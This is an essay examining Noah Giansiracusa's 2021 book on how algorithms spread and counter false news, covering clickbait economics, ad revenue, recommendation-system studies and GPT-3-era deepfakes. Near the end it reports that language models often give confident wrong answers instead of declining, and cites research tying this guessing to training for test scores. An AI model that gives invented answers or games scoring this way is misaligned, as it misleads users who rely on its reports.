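# Noah Giansiracusa's "How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News" (2021): its arguments, its reception and how its claims have aged

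## What does the book argue, and how was it received?

*How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* is a book for general readers by the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa about how computer programs help produce, spread, finance and detect false news. Apress, a technology imprint of the Springer group, published it in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT brought artificial intelligence (AI) to a mass audience.

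When the book came out, Giansiracusa was an assistant professor of mathematics and data science at Bentley University, a business-focused university just outside Boston. He has a doctorate from Brown University and came to the subject from pure mathematics. In *Shopping for an Algorithm* (2022), an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin for The Markup, he traced the book to a course he had taught on data-driven algorithms, where mathematics kept coming up in connection with questions about misinformation. The book is a synthesis rather than original research, and in the acknowledgements he thanks a long list of technology journalists whose work he relied on.

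Giansiracusa wrote *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* for people with no knowledge of mathematics, computing or journalism, and set out to gather scattered investigations and studies into one narrative. The publisher's description also lists business leaders as intended readers, with a secondary audience of technical people who want to see the social effects of their work.

Giansiracusa uses "fake news" for both misinformation, which is false information that people spread whether or not they mean to mislead, and disinformation, which is deliberately false or misleading. Someone who invents a miracle cure to sell pills produces disinformation, and an uncle who passes the claim on in good faith spreads misinformation. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out. A data-driven algorithm adjusts itself to fit a set of examples, its training data, so programmers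 do not write out every rule. A program for spotting hate speech might start from thousands of posts that people have labelled hateful or harmless. Deep learning does this with neural networks, which are simple calculations in several connected layers. Training gradually changes their numerical settings until the output fits the examples.

The first of the book's nine chapters covers the economics of online news. Chapters 2 and 3 are about AI-generated text, photos and video, with GPT-3 (a program that writes by predicting the next word) and deepfakes as the main examples. Chapters 4 to 6 discuss YouTube's recommendations, automated lie detection and Google's search products, in that order. Chapter 7 covers advertising money, chapter 8 covers Facebook and Twitter, and chapter 9 is a practical guide to fact-checking tools.

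Giansiracusa's main claim is that false news is chiefly a problem of incentives. Publishers and platforms earn money from attention, and accuracy does little to attract it, so algorithms that maximise attention amplify falsehood even when nobody at the company wants that. The same techniques can help fight false news, for instance by flagging hate speech or moving verified sources up a page of search results, but only while people supervise them. He argues that they need supervision because even the best AI systems of the time "just find patterns", without common sense or abstract concepts (quoted in Mastantuono's *The Mathematics of Misinformation*, an article about the book for Bentley's website). He doesn't expect the companies to provide that supervision, and wants federal oversight that would make Google, Facebook and other sellers of digital advertising disclose more about their algorithms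 and hold them accountable for the results.

This puts him between two camps. Some people expect machine learning to clean up the news by itself, a hope he lists in the introduction among the rumours he means to examine. Others regard algorithms as a power that nobody can resist. In the 2022 interview he complained that some commentators think algorithms know us better than we know ourselves, while others think them too stupid to detect hate speech. He compared algorithms to aircraft. Passengers who know nothing about aeronautics still fly, he argued, because they trust the government to regulate aircraft, and nobody proposes getting rid of planes because some of them crash. The comparison seems a good answer to the complaint that algorithms are too complicated to regulate. It is less useful as a guide to what the regulator should do, because people don't agree on what counts as fake news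 as they do on what counts as a plane crash.

### From pageviews to false news

The book's economic argument begins with how websites make money. Advertisers usually pay each time a visitor sees or clicks on an ad, so a site's income rises with its traffic. Owners who hope to sell their site also need traffic, and Giansiracusa suspects that selling is the real goal of most blog owners. His example is the Huffington Post, which AOL bought in 2011 for roughly ten times its yearly advertising revenue of $31 million.

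The company then passes the incentive on to its writers. In the mid-2000s, blogs commonly paid a flat rate, often five or ten dollars a post. Gawker, a New York gossip site, switched to a monthly salary plus a bonus based on each writer's pageviews, and put up a large board in the office with a live tally. Other blogs followed. A pageview is one recorded visit to a web page, and it counts whether or not the visitor reads a word, so a writer's bonus depends mostly on the headlines.

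Checking facts then stops making financial sense. If an ad brings in one dollar per thousand views, a post with 100,000 views earns $100 whether its author spent a week reporting the story or an hour making it up, and the second author can spend the rest of the week writing more. Posts also lose their audience quickly, which rewards volume. Mistakes can even increase revenue, because readers who come back to complain in the comments generate more clicks.

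Giansiracusa concedes that this is a simplification. Some readers follow a blog because it is reliable, and a long, technical post about COVID-19 drew more than forty million reads early in the pandemic. The argument applies best to people who pick stories from a social media feed or a news aggregator, where they notice the headline first and barely notice the publisher.

He argues that cheap posts become a national problem because larger outlets pick up stories from smaller ones. He sorts online news into three tiers by size. Small local or specialist blogs are at the bottom, the blogs of newspapers and broadcasters are in the middle, and the main news sites are at the top. The middle tier carries the parent organization's logo but tends to have lower standards. A small blog publishes a tip without checking it. A blogger one tier up, short of material, repeats the story but reports only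 that the small blog has reported it, which is true even if the story is false. Other bloggers quote that post and one another until the original source is hard to find. By then the story is so popular that a national paper can cover the uproar as news.

The evidence that stories climb from blogs to major outlets is uneven. The most direct evidence is the marketer Ryan Holiday's confession, in *Trust Me, I'm Lying*, that he placed stories with small blogs so that larger outlets would pick them up. Giansiracusa also cites a survey in which nearly nine out of ten journalists reported using blogs for research, but it dates from January 2010, eleven years before the book came out. His example from the 2020 election fits badly because it began in a large newspaper, the *New York Post*. The article, which relied on one anonymous source who claimed decades of voter fraud, was picked up by Breitbart,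 the Daily Caller and others, and then by Fox News. This looks more like a story moving among established outlets than one rising from small blogs. The Harvard researchers from whom he took the case also put more of the blame on popular news outlets than on social media.

Giansiracusa argues that subscriptions give newspapers a reason to guard their reputations, because readers who feel misled can cancel. The "yellow press" of the late nineteenth century sold single copies on the street under lurid headlines, and buyers had already paid by the time they found the story was thin. He credits the *New York Times* with the shift to subscriptions around 1900 and regards the online paywall, which the *Wall Street Journal* pioneered, as a partial return to that model. The mechanism is plausible, but he gives no measure of accuracy before and after the shift. He also repeats as fact William Randolph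 Hearst's supposed promise to "furnish the war" with Spain, which many historians doubt he made. He is clearer about the limits of the remedy. People with little money will still rely on free sites, and most readers pay for only a few well-known titles, so smaller publishers depend entirely on advertising.

### Three publishers

Paris Wade and Ben Goldman, both twenty-six and previously unemployed restaurant workers, ran LibertyWritersNews.com. The site collected tens of millions of pageviews in six months of 2016 and earned more than $40,000 a month at its peak. They tracked each post's traffic to learn what worked. *Inside a Long Beach Web operation that makes up stories about Trump* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2016) reports that their Facebook page gained more than 20,000 followers in a day and a night, and that they posted under the false names Paris Swade and Danny Gold. "We're the new yellow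 journalists," Wade told the reporter. According to Giansiracusa, neither man believed anything they published.

About 95 percent of the site's traffic came from its 800,000 Facebook followers, which does not fit well with the comparison to street-corner newspapers. The followers had signed up for more stories, much as subscribers do, instead of falling for a single headline, and the false stories did not drive enough of them away to hurt the business. Publishers can evidently earn loyalty by telling readers what they want to hear, and the argument from subscriptions has to account for that.

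Jestin Coler, a 40-year-old registered Democrat, started with a different motive. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he entered the business in 2013 to plant absurd stories among the far right and then expose them as fiction. The stories spread so well that he built a company with a couple of dozen writers. One of its sites, the Denver Guardian, looked like a local newspaper and displayed the local weather, but its only news story was invented. It reported the death of an FBI agent supposedly linked to leaks of Hillary Clinton's emails, and Facebook users shared it more than half a million times. Coler claimed over one and a half million views for the site in ten days, and he was making about $20,000 a month from advertising across all his sites. His is the strongest of the three cases for the thesis, because the money kept him going after his stated purpose had failed.

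The third case is imitation local newspapers. Giansiracusa says that about a fifth of American local papers had closed in the decade before the book. Other operators began publishing in their place. At the end of 2019 the *Columbia Journalism Review* described a network of nearly 500 websites with names like East Michigan News and Hickory Sun, all linked to the businessman Brian Timpone. One company, Metric Media, had set up almost half of them within a year. The network published more than 50,000 stories in two weeks, only about a hundred of them with a human reporter's byline. The rest came from automated services and press releases, using methods Giansiracusa likens to bulk copying and pasting. A year later the *New York Times* counted more than a thousand sites, over twice the number of papers owned by the largest genuine newspaper chain, and reported that think tanks, political operatives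 and companies were ordering articles from them.

Pageviews explain little of this. The clients paid for influence, and the freelance writers earned between a few dollars and a few dozen dollars per article regardless of traffic. Advertising economics explains only why the real papers had closed. Giansiracusa notes that the network stopped short of outright fake news. So the case supports his broad claim that money shapes what people read, but not his narrower claim that the pageview is most to blame.

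### Google's advertising money

Wade, Goldman and Coler needed someone to bring them advertisers, and chapter 7 is about Google, which does most of this work. Google sells ad space on its own pages and, for a fee, places ads on other people's websites. Mastantuono reports from the book that it delivers more than 30 billion ad impressions a day, far too many for staff to inspect. When a visitor opens a page, software offers the space to several advertising exchanges, which bid for it within moments on behalf of brands. A carmaker can therefore pay for a false story without knowing that the site exists. Giansiracusa writes that Google has acted against this flow of money, but reluctantly.

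The chapter's revenue estimate comes from *The Quarter Billion Dollar Question* (2019), a report by the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit that rates news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. The group estimated that about 20,000 suspect websites earned $235 million a year from advertising, $86.7 million of it through Google. It sampled about 1,700 sites, estimated each one's traffic from its position in a public ranking, assumed a price of $0.70 per thousand pageviews, and scaled the result up to the full list. To divide the money among companies, it recorded which ad exchanges bid for space on each site and assumed that every bidder had the same chance of winning.

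Both figures are therefore rough, especially Google's. Google supplied ads to 70 percent of the sampled sites but accounted for only 37 percent of the estimated payments to suspect sites, and that share depends on the assumption of equal chances. The total is proportional to the assumed price, so at the $2.80 per thousand views that other studies had found, it would be $940 million. The Global Disinformation Index called its estimate a lower bound, and the case of LibertyWritersNews suggests that this was true for successful sites. At $0.70 per thousand views, Wade and Goldman would have needed some 57 million pageviews in a month to earn $40,000. However, the list of sites included RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the financial blog ZeroHedge, which are not invented newspapers like the Denver Guardian, so the total covers a good deal more than the trade that chapter 1 describes. The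 organisation was also developing a rating tool for advertising companies, so it stood to benefit if the problem looked large.

Even so, the estimate gives a useful sense of scale. Google's advertising revenue in 2020 was nearly $150 billion, about 1,700 times what the estimate suggests it passed on to the suspect sites in a year. Money on this scale can keep a small publisher of false news in business while making no visible difference to Google, so indifference seems to me a better explanation than greed, despite the chapter's title, "Avarice of Advertising".

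That supports his case for outside oversight, because a company has little reason of its own to police money it would hardly miss.

### Reception

Independent reviews of the book are few and short. The fullest by a mathematician is Wood's (2022), for the Mathematical Association of America. Wood found the exposition precise and brisk, recommended the book as supplementary reading for courses on data science or social media, and liked how it connects deepfakes and automated lie detection with their predecessors, photographic manipulation and the polygraph. He also called it a snapshot of 2021 and warned that "some of the specifics may not age well", although he expected the general principles to last.

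The American Mathematical Society's *Notices* listed the book in its monthly Bookshelf column, which states that a listing is not an endorsement. Kochalski (2022), writing in *New and Noteworthy Titles on our Bookshelf*, praised the friendly tone and the chapters that can be read in any order, but noted a "pro-democrat slant". Wood, by contrast, thought Giansiracusa did a good job of staying neutral. One passage partly supports Kochalski's criticism. When Giansiracusa mentions that Wade later ran for the Nevada state assembly and lost to a Democrat, he adds "fortunately so, I think we can all agree". But he also says openly that Coler was a Democrat, and the slant shows more in such asides than in the economic argument, which would work the same way for a left-wing audience.

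In a third review, from library science, Perez (2021), *Humans and Machines on Social Media and Fake News*, discussed the book together with the sociologist Christopher Bail's *Breaking the Social Media Prism* and argued that both authors overlooked what librarians can offer. Perez concluded from the two books that AI could not yet detect or prevent false news adequately, least of all outside English, and that this left work for people trained in judging sources. None of the three reviewers tested the pageview argument or the revenue figures against other evidence, so their praise is mainly for the book's clear explanations.

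The best-known praise for *How Algorithms Create and Prevent Fake News* comes from endorsements that the publisher printed in its description of the book. Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, called it "a joy to read" and the best guide to the struggle over truth online. Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called it "the perfect starting point" for newcomers to digital media. According to Mastantuono, after reading the book Romer contacted Giansiracusa to work with him on ways to keep the large technology companies in check.

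In 2025 Giansiracusa published another book for general readers, *Robin Hood Math*, about how people can use mathematics to regain some control over the algorithms in their lives.

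## Do recommendation and search algorithms spread false news, as the book says?

Publishers of false news depend on other companies to bring them readers, and Giansiracusa devotes three chapters to the algorithms that do this on YouTube, Google, Facebook and Twitter. He claims that these algorithms show false or extreme material to people who would not otherwise have seen it, and that some of those people change their opinions or their votes as a result. The two claims need different evidence. The evidence for exposure is mixed but substantial. Evidence that exposure changes opinions or votes was thin in 2021 and is still hard to collect.

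### YouTube's change of goal

Until 2012 YouTube suggested the videos most likely to attract a click, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails much as pageviews reward headlines. It changed its suggestions in March of that year and its search results some months later. YouTube said it now favoured videos that increased the time people spent watching the next video and later ones. The company told Business Insider that total watch time kept growing by 50 percent a year.

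Deep learning followed in 2015, according to the book. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a two-stage system. One neural network uses a person's viewing and search history to pick a few hundred candidates from millions of videos. A second network scores the candidates, and the highest-scoring videos appear on the screen. The score estimates watch time, as The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) explains. During training, each clicked video is weighted by the minutes watched, while each ignored video has a weight of one.

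In an invented example, YouTube offers each of two videos to 1,000 people. A hundred people click on the first and watch for half a minute each, a total of 50 minutes. Only 40 click on the second, but they watch for ten minutes each, a total of 400. A ranking by clicks puts the first video on top. The watch-time model's score is roughly the minutes watched divided by the number of people who did not click, which is 50/900, or 0.06, for the first video and 400/960, or 0.42, for the second.

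In 2018 YouTube added reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow them. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a version that added up the rewards over four to ten hours, so a video could be credited with what people watched later. One refinement raised viewing time by 0.85 percent in a live test. If that held across the whole site, where people watch about a billion hours a day, it would add more than eight million hours a day. But a few hours is much too short a horizon for the program to plan anyone's gradual conversion to extremism, as people sometimes say it does.

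None of these goals involves politics or truth. Giansiracusa attributes the success of conspiracy videos to an "accidental synergy", a phrase Mastantuono quotes. Fear and anger keep people watching, and a theory about a hidden plot always leaves more to reveal in the next video. When YouTube lines up similar videos by different people, viewers feel that independent sources agree, even if each claim looks implausible by itself. The program only needs data showing that people who watch one of these videos tend to watch another.

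This account helps to settle an old disagreement over YouTube's use of watch time. Critics inside and outside the company told Fortune (2019) that the measure rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, while a spokeswoman said that YouTube had adopted it to reduce clickbait. Both can be right, because ranking by watch time demotes videos that viewers quickly abandon but also promotes long rants that they keep watching.

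### Brazil

The book's main political example is Jair Bolsonaro, who was a marginal Brazilian congressman with a large YouTube following before winning the presidency in 2018. Max Fisher and Amanda Taub investigated his rise for the New York Times in 2019. They met a teenager whose interest in the far right began when YouTube recommended videos by a guitar teacher who also ranted about politics. A local official of Bolsonaro's party credited YouTube with most of the party's recruitment, including his own.

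Two groups of researchers looked for a pattern behind such stories. Virgilio Almeida's team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais analysed transcripts of thousands of videos and the comments below them. It found that right-wing channels had gained viewers much faster than others, and that favourable mentions of Bolsonaro multiplied in the months after YouTube changed its algorithm, when polls still showed he was deeply unpopular. A team at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center programmed a server in Brazil to open a popular channel or search term, follow the top recommendations, and then follow the recommendations on those pages, repeating this thousands of times. The recommendations often led from politics, and even from entertainment, to right-wing conspiracy channels, and from one far-right channel to many more.

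YouTube disputed the methods and said that its internal data contradicted the findings, but refused to release that data. It confirmed one result, that people who searched for information about Zika could end up on conspiracy channels, and promised to change its search tool. Doctors in the north-east of the country said that patients had refused vaccines and mosquito control after watching such videos. Exposure to the videos is well established in this case, but the evidence of their effect on patients comes from the doctors' reports.

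The political case is weaker. The Harvard crawl recorded which videos YouTube recommended, but not how many people watched them. The Internet Governance Project objected to investigations of this kind, arguing that recommendation paths prove nothing about a platform's influence on beliefs or elections. Brazil was also in a deep recession, and corruption scandals had discredited the established parties. The supply of videos matters too. Munger, in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, argues that from about 2013 to 2017 the far right made nearly all the English-language political videos in the style of the internet rather than television. Any program that detected an interest in that style would have recommended far-right videos, because there was little else to recommend.

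### Accounts with no history

Giansiracusa warns that many outside studies of YouTube used accounts that were not logged in and had no viewing history. This matters because YouTube bases its suggestions on what each person has watched. In December 2019 Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev reported that YouTube steered people away from radical videos, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that they had never logged in. According to Quartz, the pair acknowledged the limitation but doubted that it made a drastic difference. The same objection equally weakens the book's best evidence, the Harvard crawl, which started from channels and search terms rather than a real person's viewing history.

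Later researchers got around the problem by following real people. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used the ratings company Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which included more than 21 million views of YouTube videos. The audience for far-right videos was small and stable, and its viewers also tended to visit far-right websites. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused the viewing. This overlap alone does not rule out influence, because someone whom YouTube had converted would presumably start reading far-right websites too. But the records cover the years in which Giansiracusa says the harm occurred.

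Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) monitored 1,181 people after YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce the spread of fringe material. Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023) reports that only 6 percent watched extremist videos, and that most of those had deliberately subscribed to extremist channels. YouTube rarely suggested fringe videos to people who had shown little interest in them. The study has no data from before the change, so YouTube may have fixed a serious problem, or the problem may never have been large. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* quotes the researchers' warning that even a little amplification of extremist material can do damage.

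Two further studies separated the effect of YouTube's recommendations from viewers' own choices. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then kept watching what the person had watched, while others only followed recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos, which suggests that the heaviest viewers of partisan videos were choosing more partisan content than the recommender would have led them to.

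Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 artificial accounts to resemble viewers of different political leanings. Recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts followed them, but a growing share came from channels that the researchers classed as problematic, including conspiracy and alt-right channels. That share never rose above 2.5 percent, yet more than a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation, which is a great deal of exposure on a site of YouTube's size.

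The best evidence on whether YouTube's recommendations change beliefs comes from four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Lucas, Mariman and colleagues (2025) built a YouTube-like video site and gave participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on opinions. The researchers told Princeton SPIA that they could rule out even modest effects in the short term, but not effects that build up over years or are confined to a small group of vulnerable viewers. The most worrying cases from Brazil involved long-term exposure and vulnerable viewers.

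### Facebook's weighted sum

Facebook ranks posts by predicted reactions. The clearest account is in Giansiracusa's 2022 article for the American Mathematical Society's *Notices*, which is more exact than a book for general readers could be. For each post that a user might see, Facebook predicts the probability q_i of each possible reaction, such as a like, a share or a long comment. It multiplies each probability by a weight w_i and adds up the results:

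v = Σ w_i q_i

Posts with a higher value v appear nearer the top. The weights also depend on how close the user is to the person who posted. Facebook gives a negative weight to the probability that a post breaks its rules, so posts more likely to break them appear lower.

The choice of weights can reverse the order of two posts. In an invented example, a user has a 0.20 probability of liking post A and a 0.01 probability of giving it an angry reaction. For post B, the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.05. Facebook originally gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like. With weights of 1 and 5, A scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and B scores 0.08 + 0.25 = 0.33, so B ranks first. With the angry weight at 0, A ranks first, with 0.20 to B's 0.08.

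Facebook eventually cut the angry weight to 0, after its researchers found that angry reactions went together with misinformation and divisive politics. This became widely known through internal documents that Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, released in the autumn of 2021. The documents support the book's argument, but Giansiracusa did not have them when he wrote it, as the book had appeared that July. They also include an estimate of how lowering the rank of repeatedly shared posts would affect misinformation. If a user shares a friend's post and a third person shares it again, the post has travelled two steps from its source. Facebook's researchers estimated that ranking posts with long chains of this kind much lower would reduce political and civic misinformation by about 25 percent for links and 50 percent for photos. Since Facebook could reduce misinformation this much by changing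 its ranking, it has some responsibility for the amount that spread.

In 2022 Giansiracusa proposed letting users set the algorithm's weights. Someone who dislikes arguing with strangers could reduce the weight given to long comments and angry reactions, and someone who often receives abuse could strengthen the penalty for hate speech. In the interview with The Markup, he also suggested switches for the personal data the algorithm may use, and presets such as "news junkie" for people who don't want to adjust every setting. He called the proposal a compromise because Haugen wanted posts in chronological order, while his version still ranks them by engagement. He admitted that he did not know how it would affect misinformation overall. It may do little to reduce it, because the people who most enjoy angry falsehoods have the least reason to turn them down, and some of the harm falls on others.

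### Google's random walk

Days after the 2016 presidential election, the top result in a Google search for "final election results" was a blog post that falsely said Donald Trump had won the popular vote. In a 2022 article, Giansiracusa traces this kind of error to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking pages.

PageRank imagines a visitor who wanders the web at random. At each step the visitor follows a link on the current page with probability p, or jumps to any page at all with probability 1 − p. A page's score is the share of time the visitor spends there. If there are N pages in all, and L_j is the number of links on page j, the score of page i is

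x_i = (1 − p)/N + p Σ x_j/L_j

where the sum covers every page j that links to page i. A link from a much-visited page therefore counts for more than a link from an obscure one, and the formula takes no account of what any page says.

That makes it possible to raise a page's score artificially. Suppose p is 0.85 and a propagandist sets up 1,000 empty pages that nobody links to, each with a single link to the same false story. Each empty page has the minimum score of (1 − p)/N and passes 85 percent of it to the story. The story's score is then 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times the minimum. Disinformation campaigns, some run by foreign governments, built networks of sites that linked to one another and drew further links from popular far-right outlets. A single link from a site like Breitbart could also raise an obscure post in the rankings without any coordinated campaign.

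Google responded by adding human judgement. By Giansiracusa's account in 2022, about 30,000 low-paid contract workers assessed search results using a 168-page manual. Their ratings train programs that work alongside PageRank and direct assessments of news sources. He says Google has made tremendous progress since 2016, mainly because it accepted that a formula was not enough. The reasoning is sound, but Google keeps the details secret and he doesn't measure how much false news still reached the top of the search results.

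Search rankings may also affect belief. The book describes a controlled study in which people's opinions shifted toward whichever political candidate the rankings favoured. The researchers had deliberately slanted the results, so the study shows that biased rankings can change opinions, but not how often Google's actual rankings did so.

### What people spread on Twitter

The best-known numbers in this field come from Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018), who studied more than 125,000 chains of retweets and replies that spread across Twitter over about ten years. They compared stories that fact-checking organisations had judged true with stories judged false. False stories reached 1,500 people six times faster than true ones, and users were 70 percent more likely to retweet them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the number of followers. The largest network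 around a false story had about 50,000 users, compared with about 2,000 for a true one.

Giansiracusa notes that fact-checkers rarely check obviously true stories, so the study compared false stories with true ones that had looked suspicious. It therefore does not show that false stories spread faster than ordinary news, a caveat that many news reports left out.

It also provides little evidence about algorithms, though people often cite it in arguments against them. Twitter showed tweets mainly in chronological order until 2016, so for most of the study period people spread stories without a ranking algorithm. Automated accounts can't explain the difference either, because the study found that they sped up true and false stories about equally. But they may help false stories start spreading. Publishers of false news use these accounts to like and share a story as soon as it appears, and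 a ranking algorithm that counts this as real interest shows the story to more people. If the story is controversial, real users then react to it and the algorithm spreads it further.

### Experiments with ranked feeds

Since the book came out, researchers have published experiments that measure the effects of changing what people see. For a 2023 paper in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Their polarization and political knowledge did not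 detectably change.

This is awkward for the book, since the ranking algorithm was showing people less untrustworthy material than a time-ordered feed would have. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the experiment compared the time-ordered feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. In a companion experiment, Guess's team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Those people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about news events by the end. Their polarization and political attitudes again did not detectably change. The fall in untrustworthy material fits the leaked finding about chains of shares, but the drop in news knowledge shows that reshared posts also carried accurate news.

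Twitter looks worse in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study by Smitha Milli and colleagues. They recruited about 800 users in February 2023 and compared the tweets that the algorithm chose for them with the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the latest tweets, and 46 percent attacked the other side, compared with 38 percent. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. The researchers did not check whether any of the tweets were true, so the study supports Giansiracusa's claims about engagement better than his claims about false news.

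Two experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects on opinion. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Science*, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Those who saw fewer such posts felt warmer toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by about as much. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one moved toward conservative positions on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalty did not change.

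Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. While it was on, people had begun to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This may partly explain why the Facebook experiment, which only switched ranking off, found no change in opinions. It is also a problem for Giansiracusa's user-set weights, because someone who lowers the weight of angry reactions still has the list of accounts that the old settings helped to build.

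## What did the book say about GPT-3 and deepfakes, and what held up after ChatGPT?

Recommendation algorithms choose among existing stories and videos, whereas GPT-3 can write new stories. Deepfakes are photos, videos and voice recordings that people create or alter with deep learning. Both GPT-3 and deepfake technology changed quickly after the book came out. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the same month that Giansiracusa assessed GPT-3 in his *Notices* article.

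### How GPT-3 writes

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. In 2022 Giansiracusa illustrated this with the sentence "The dog likes to play fetch with me" and a window of six words. The program first has to predict "fetch" from "The dog likes to play". The window then moves along by one word, and the program has to predict "with" from "dog likes to play fetch". After one more move it has to predict "me", so the eight-word sentence yields three exercises. Because the answers are already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and OpenAI could use an enormous collection of web pages and books.

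The program gives a probability for every possible next word. After "The dog likes to play" it might give "fetch" 50 percent, and "chase" and "rough" 25 percent each. The error on each exercise is −log p, where p is the probability the program gave to the word that actually came next. That is 0.69 if the word was "fetch" and 1.39 if it was "rough". Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. To write, the program picks a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same headline can therefore produce many different articles, and users commonly generate several and keep the best.

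Giansiracusa gave GPT-3 the headline "Mathematician solves famed millennium problem", and it produced a story in which Andrew Wiles had published a simpler proof of the ABC conjecture. The story was plausible enough that he searched the web to see if he had missed the news. But the ABC conjecture is not one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the story dated the conjecture to the nineteenth century while saying that it had defied experts for more than 500 years.

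### A journalist, a blog and a quiz

Oliver Taylor, the invented journalist in chapter 2, had a synthetic face. Raphael Satter's July 2020 Reuters article, *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier*, reported that Taylor had placed half a dozen articles and blog posts with outlets including the Jerusalem Post and the Times of Israel. One accused a London academic and his wife of sympathising with terrorists. The University of Birmingham, where Taylor supposedly studied, had no record of him, and six experts told Reuters that his photo looked like a deepfake. A reverse image search can expose a stolen photo by finding the original, which a synthetic face does not have. Taylor's articles drew little attention online, and Reuters did not report that a program had written them. The case is good evidence that opinion editors checked identities poorly, but it does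 little to show that AI persuaded anyone.

Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 that summer to write a self-help blog under the pseudonym Adolos. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and Porr counted 26,000 visitors in two weeks. He told Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review that he supplied the headlines and introductions, and chose self-help because GPT-3 wrote attractive prose but was bad at logic. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) objected that many stories about GPT-3 misrepresented its abilities. The visitor count is also a poor measure of deception, because it includes people who left after one sentence.

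OpenAI's test is more informative. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues gave the model the headlines and subtitles of 25 news stories of about 200 words and had it write an article for each. About 80 Americans judged whether a person or a machine had written each text. They were right 52 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They were evidently paying attention, because they spotted 86 percent of the deliberately bad articles that a much smaller model had written. A second test, with Reuters stories averaging 569 words, also gave 52 percent.

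Nobody asked these people whether they believed the stories. Kreps, McCain and Brundage did study how news stories written by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, affected readers' opinions. Readers could rarely tell the stories from human writing, but reading them did little to change their views on policy.

### Truth and coherence

Giansiracusa wrote in 2022 that GPT-3's output had "a loose relationship with reality", because nothing in its training favours truth over falsehood. This is still true of a plain language model. Companies have since added web search and training on human feedback, but their products often give a confident answer when they lack the fact.

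Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens. It calculates the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50 percent gives 20 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 20. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October, reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

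Such a wide range suggests that guessing depends partly on how a company trains its product. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, argues that training for high test scores produces models that guess, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank.

The book also criticized GPT-3's long articles for losing coherence, which was fair in 2021 but is now outdated. Brown and colleagues admitted that the model contradicted itself over long passages, and in June 2021 ZME Science reported that GPT-3's disinformation convinced people only at the length of a tweet. But the test with Reuters stories shows that an ordinary news article was already short enough to pass as human-written. Current models can keep an argument consistent over many pages.

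### The flood of cheap articles

Many people expected GPT-3 to bring a flood of fake news. In November 2022 Giansiracusa wrote that it had not come "thus far". He suggested that the hard part was writing something that would go viral, which still required human input, and that most fake news was cheap to write by hand anyway.

Seven months later he sounded more worried. In *How AI Puts Elections at Risk* (2023), written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Panditharatne and Giansiracusa recalled that Russian organisations had employed hundreds of people, on a budget of more than a million dollars a month, to influence the 2016 US election. They argued that a similar or larger campaign would need a fraction of the staff with AI. They also expected fake local news sites and large numbers of automated accounts that would create an illusion of public agreement. The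 article does not mention his earlier explanation of why text that was cheap to produce had made so little difference.

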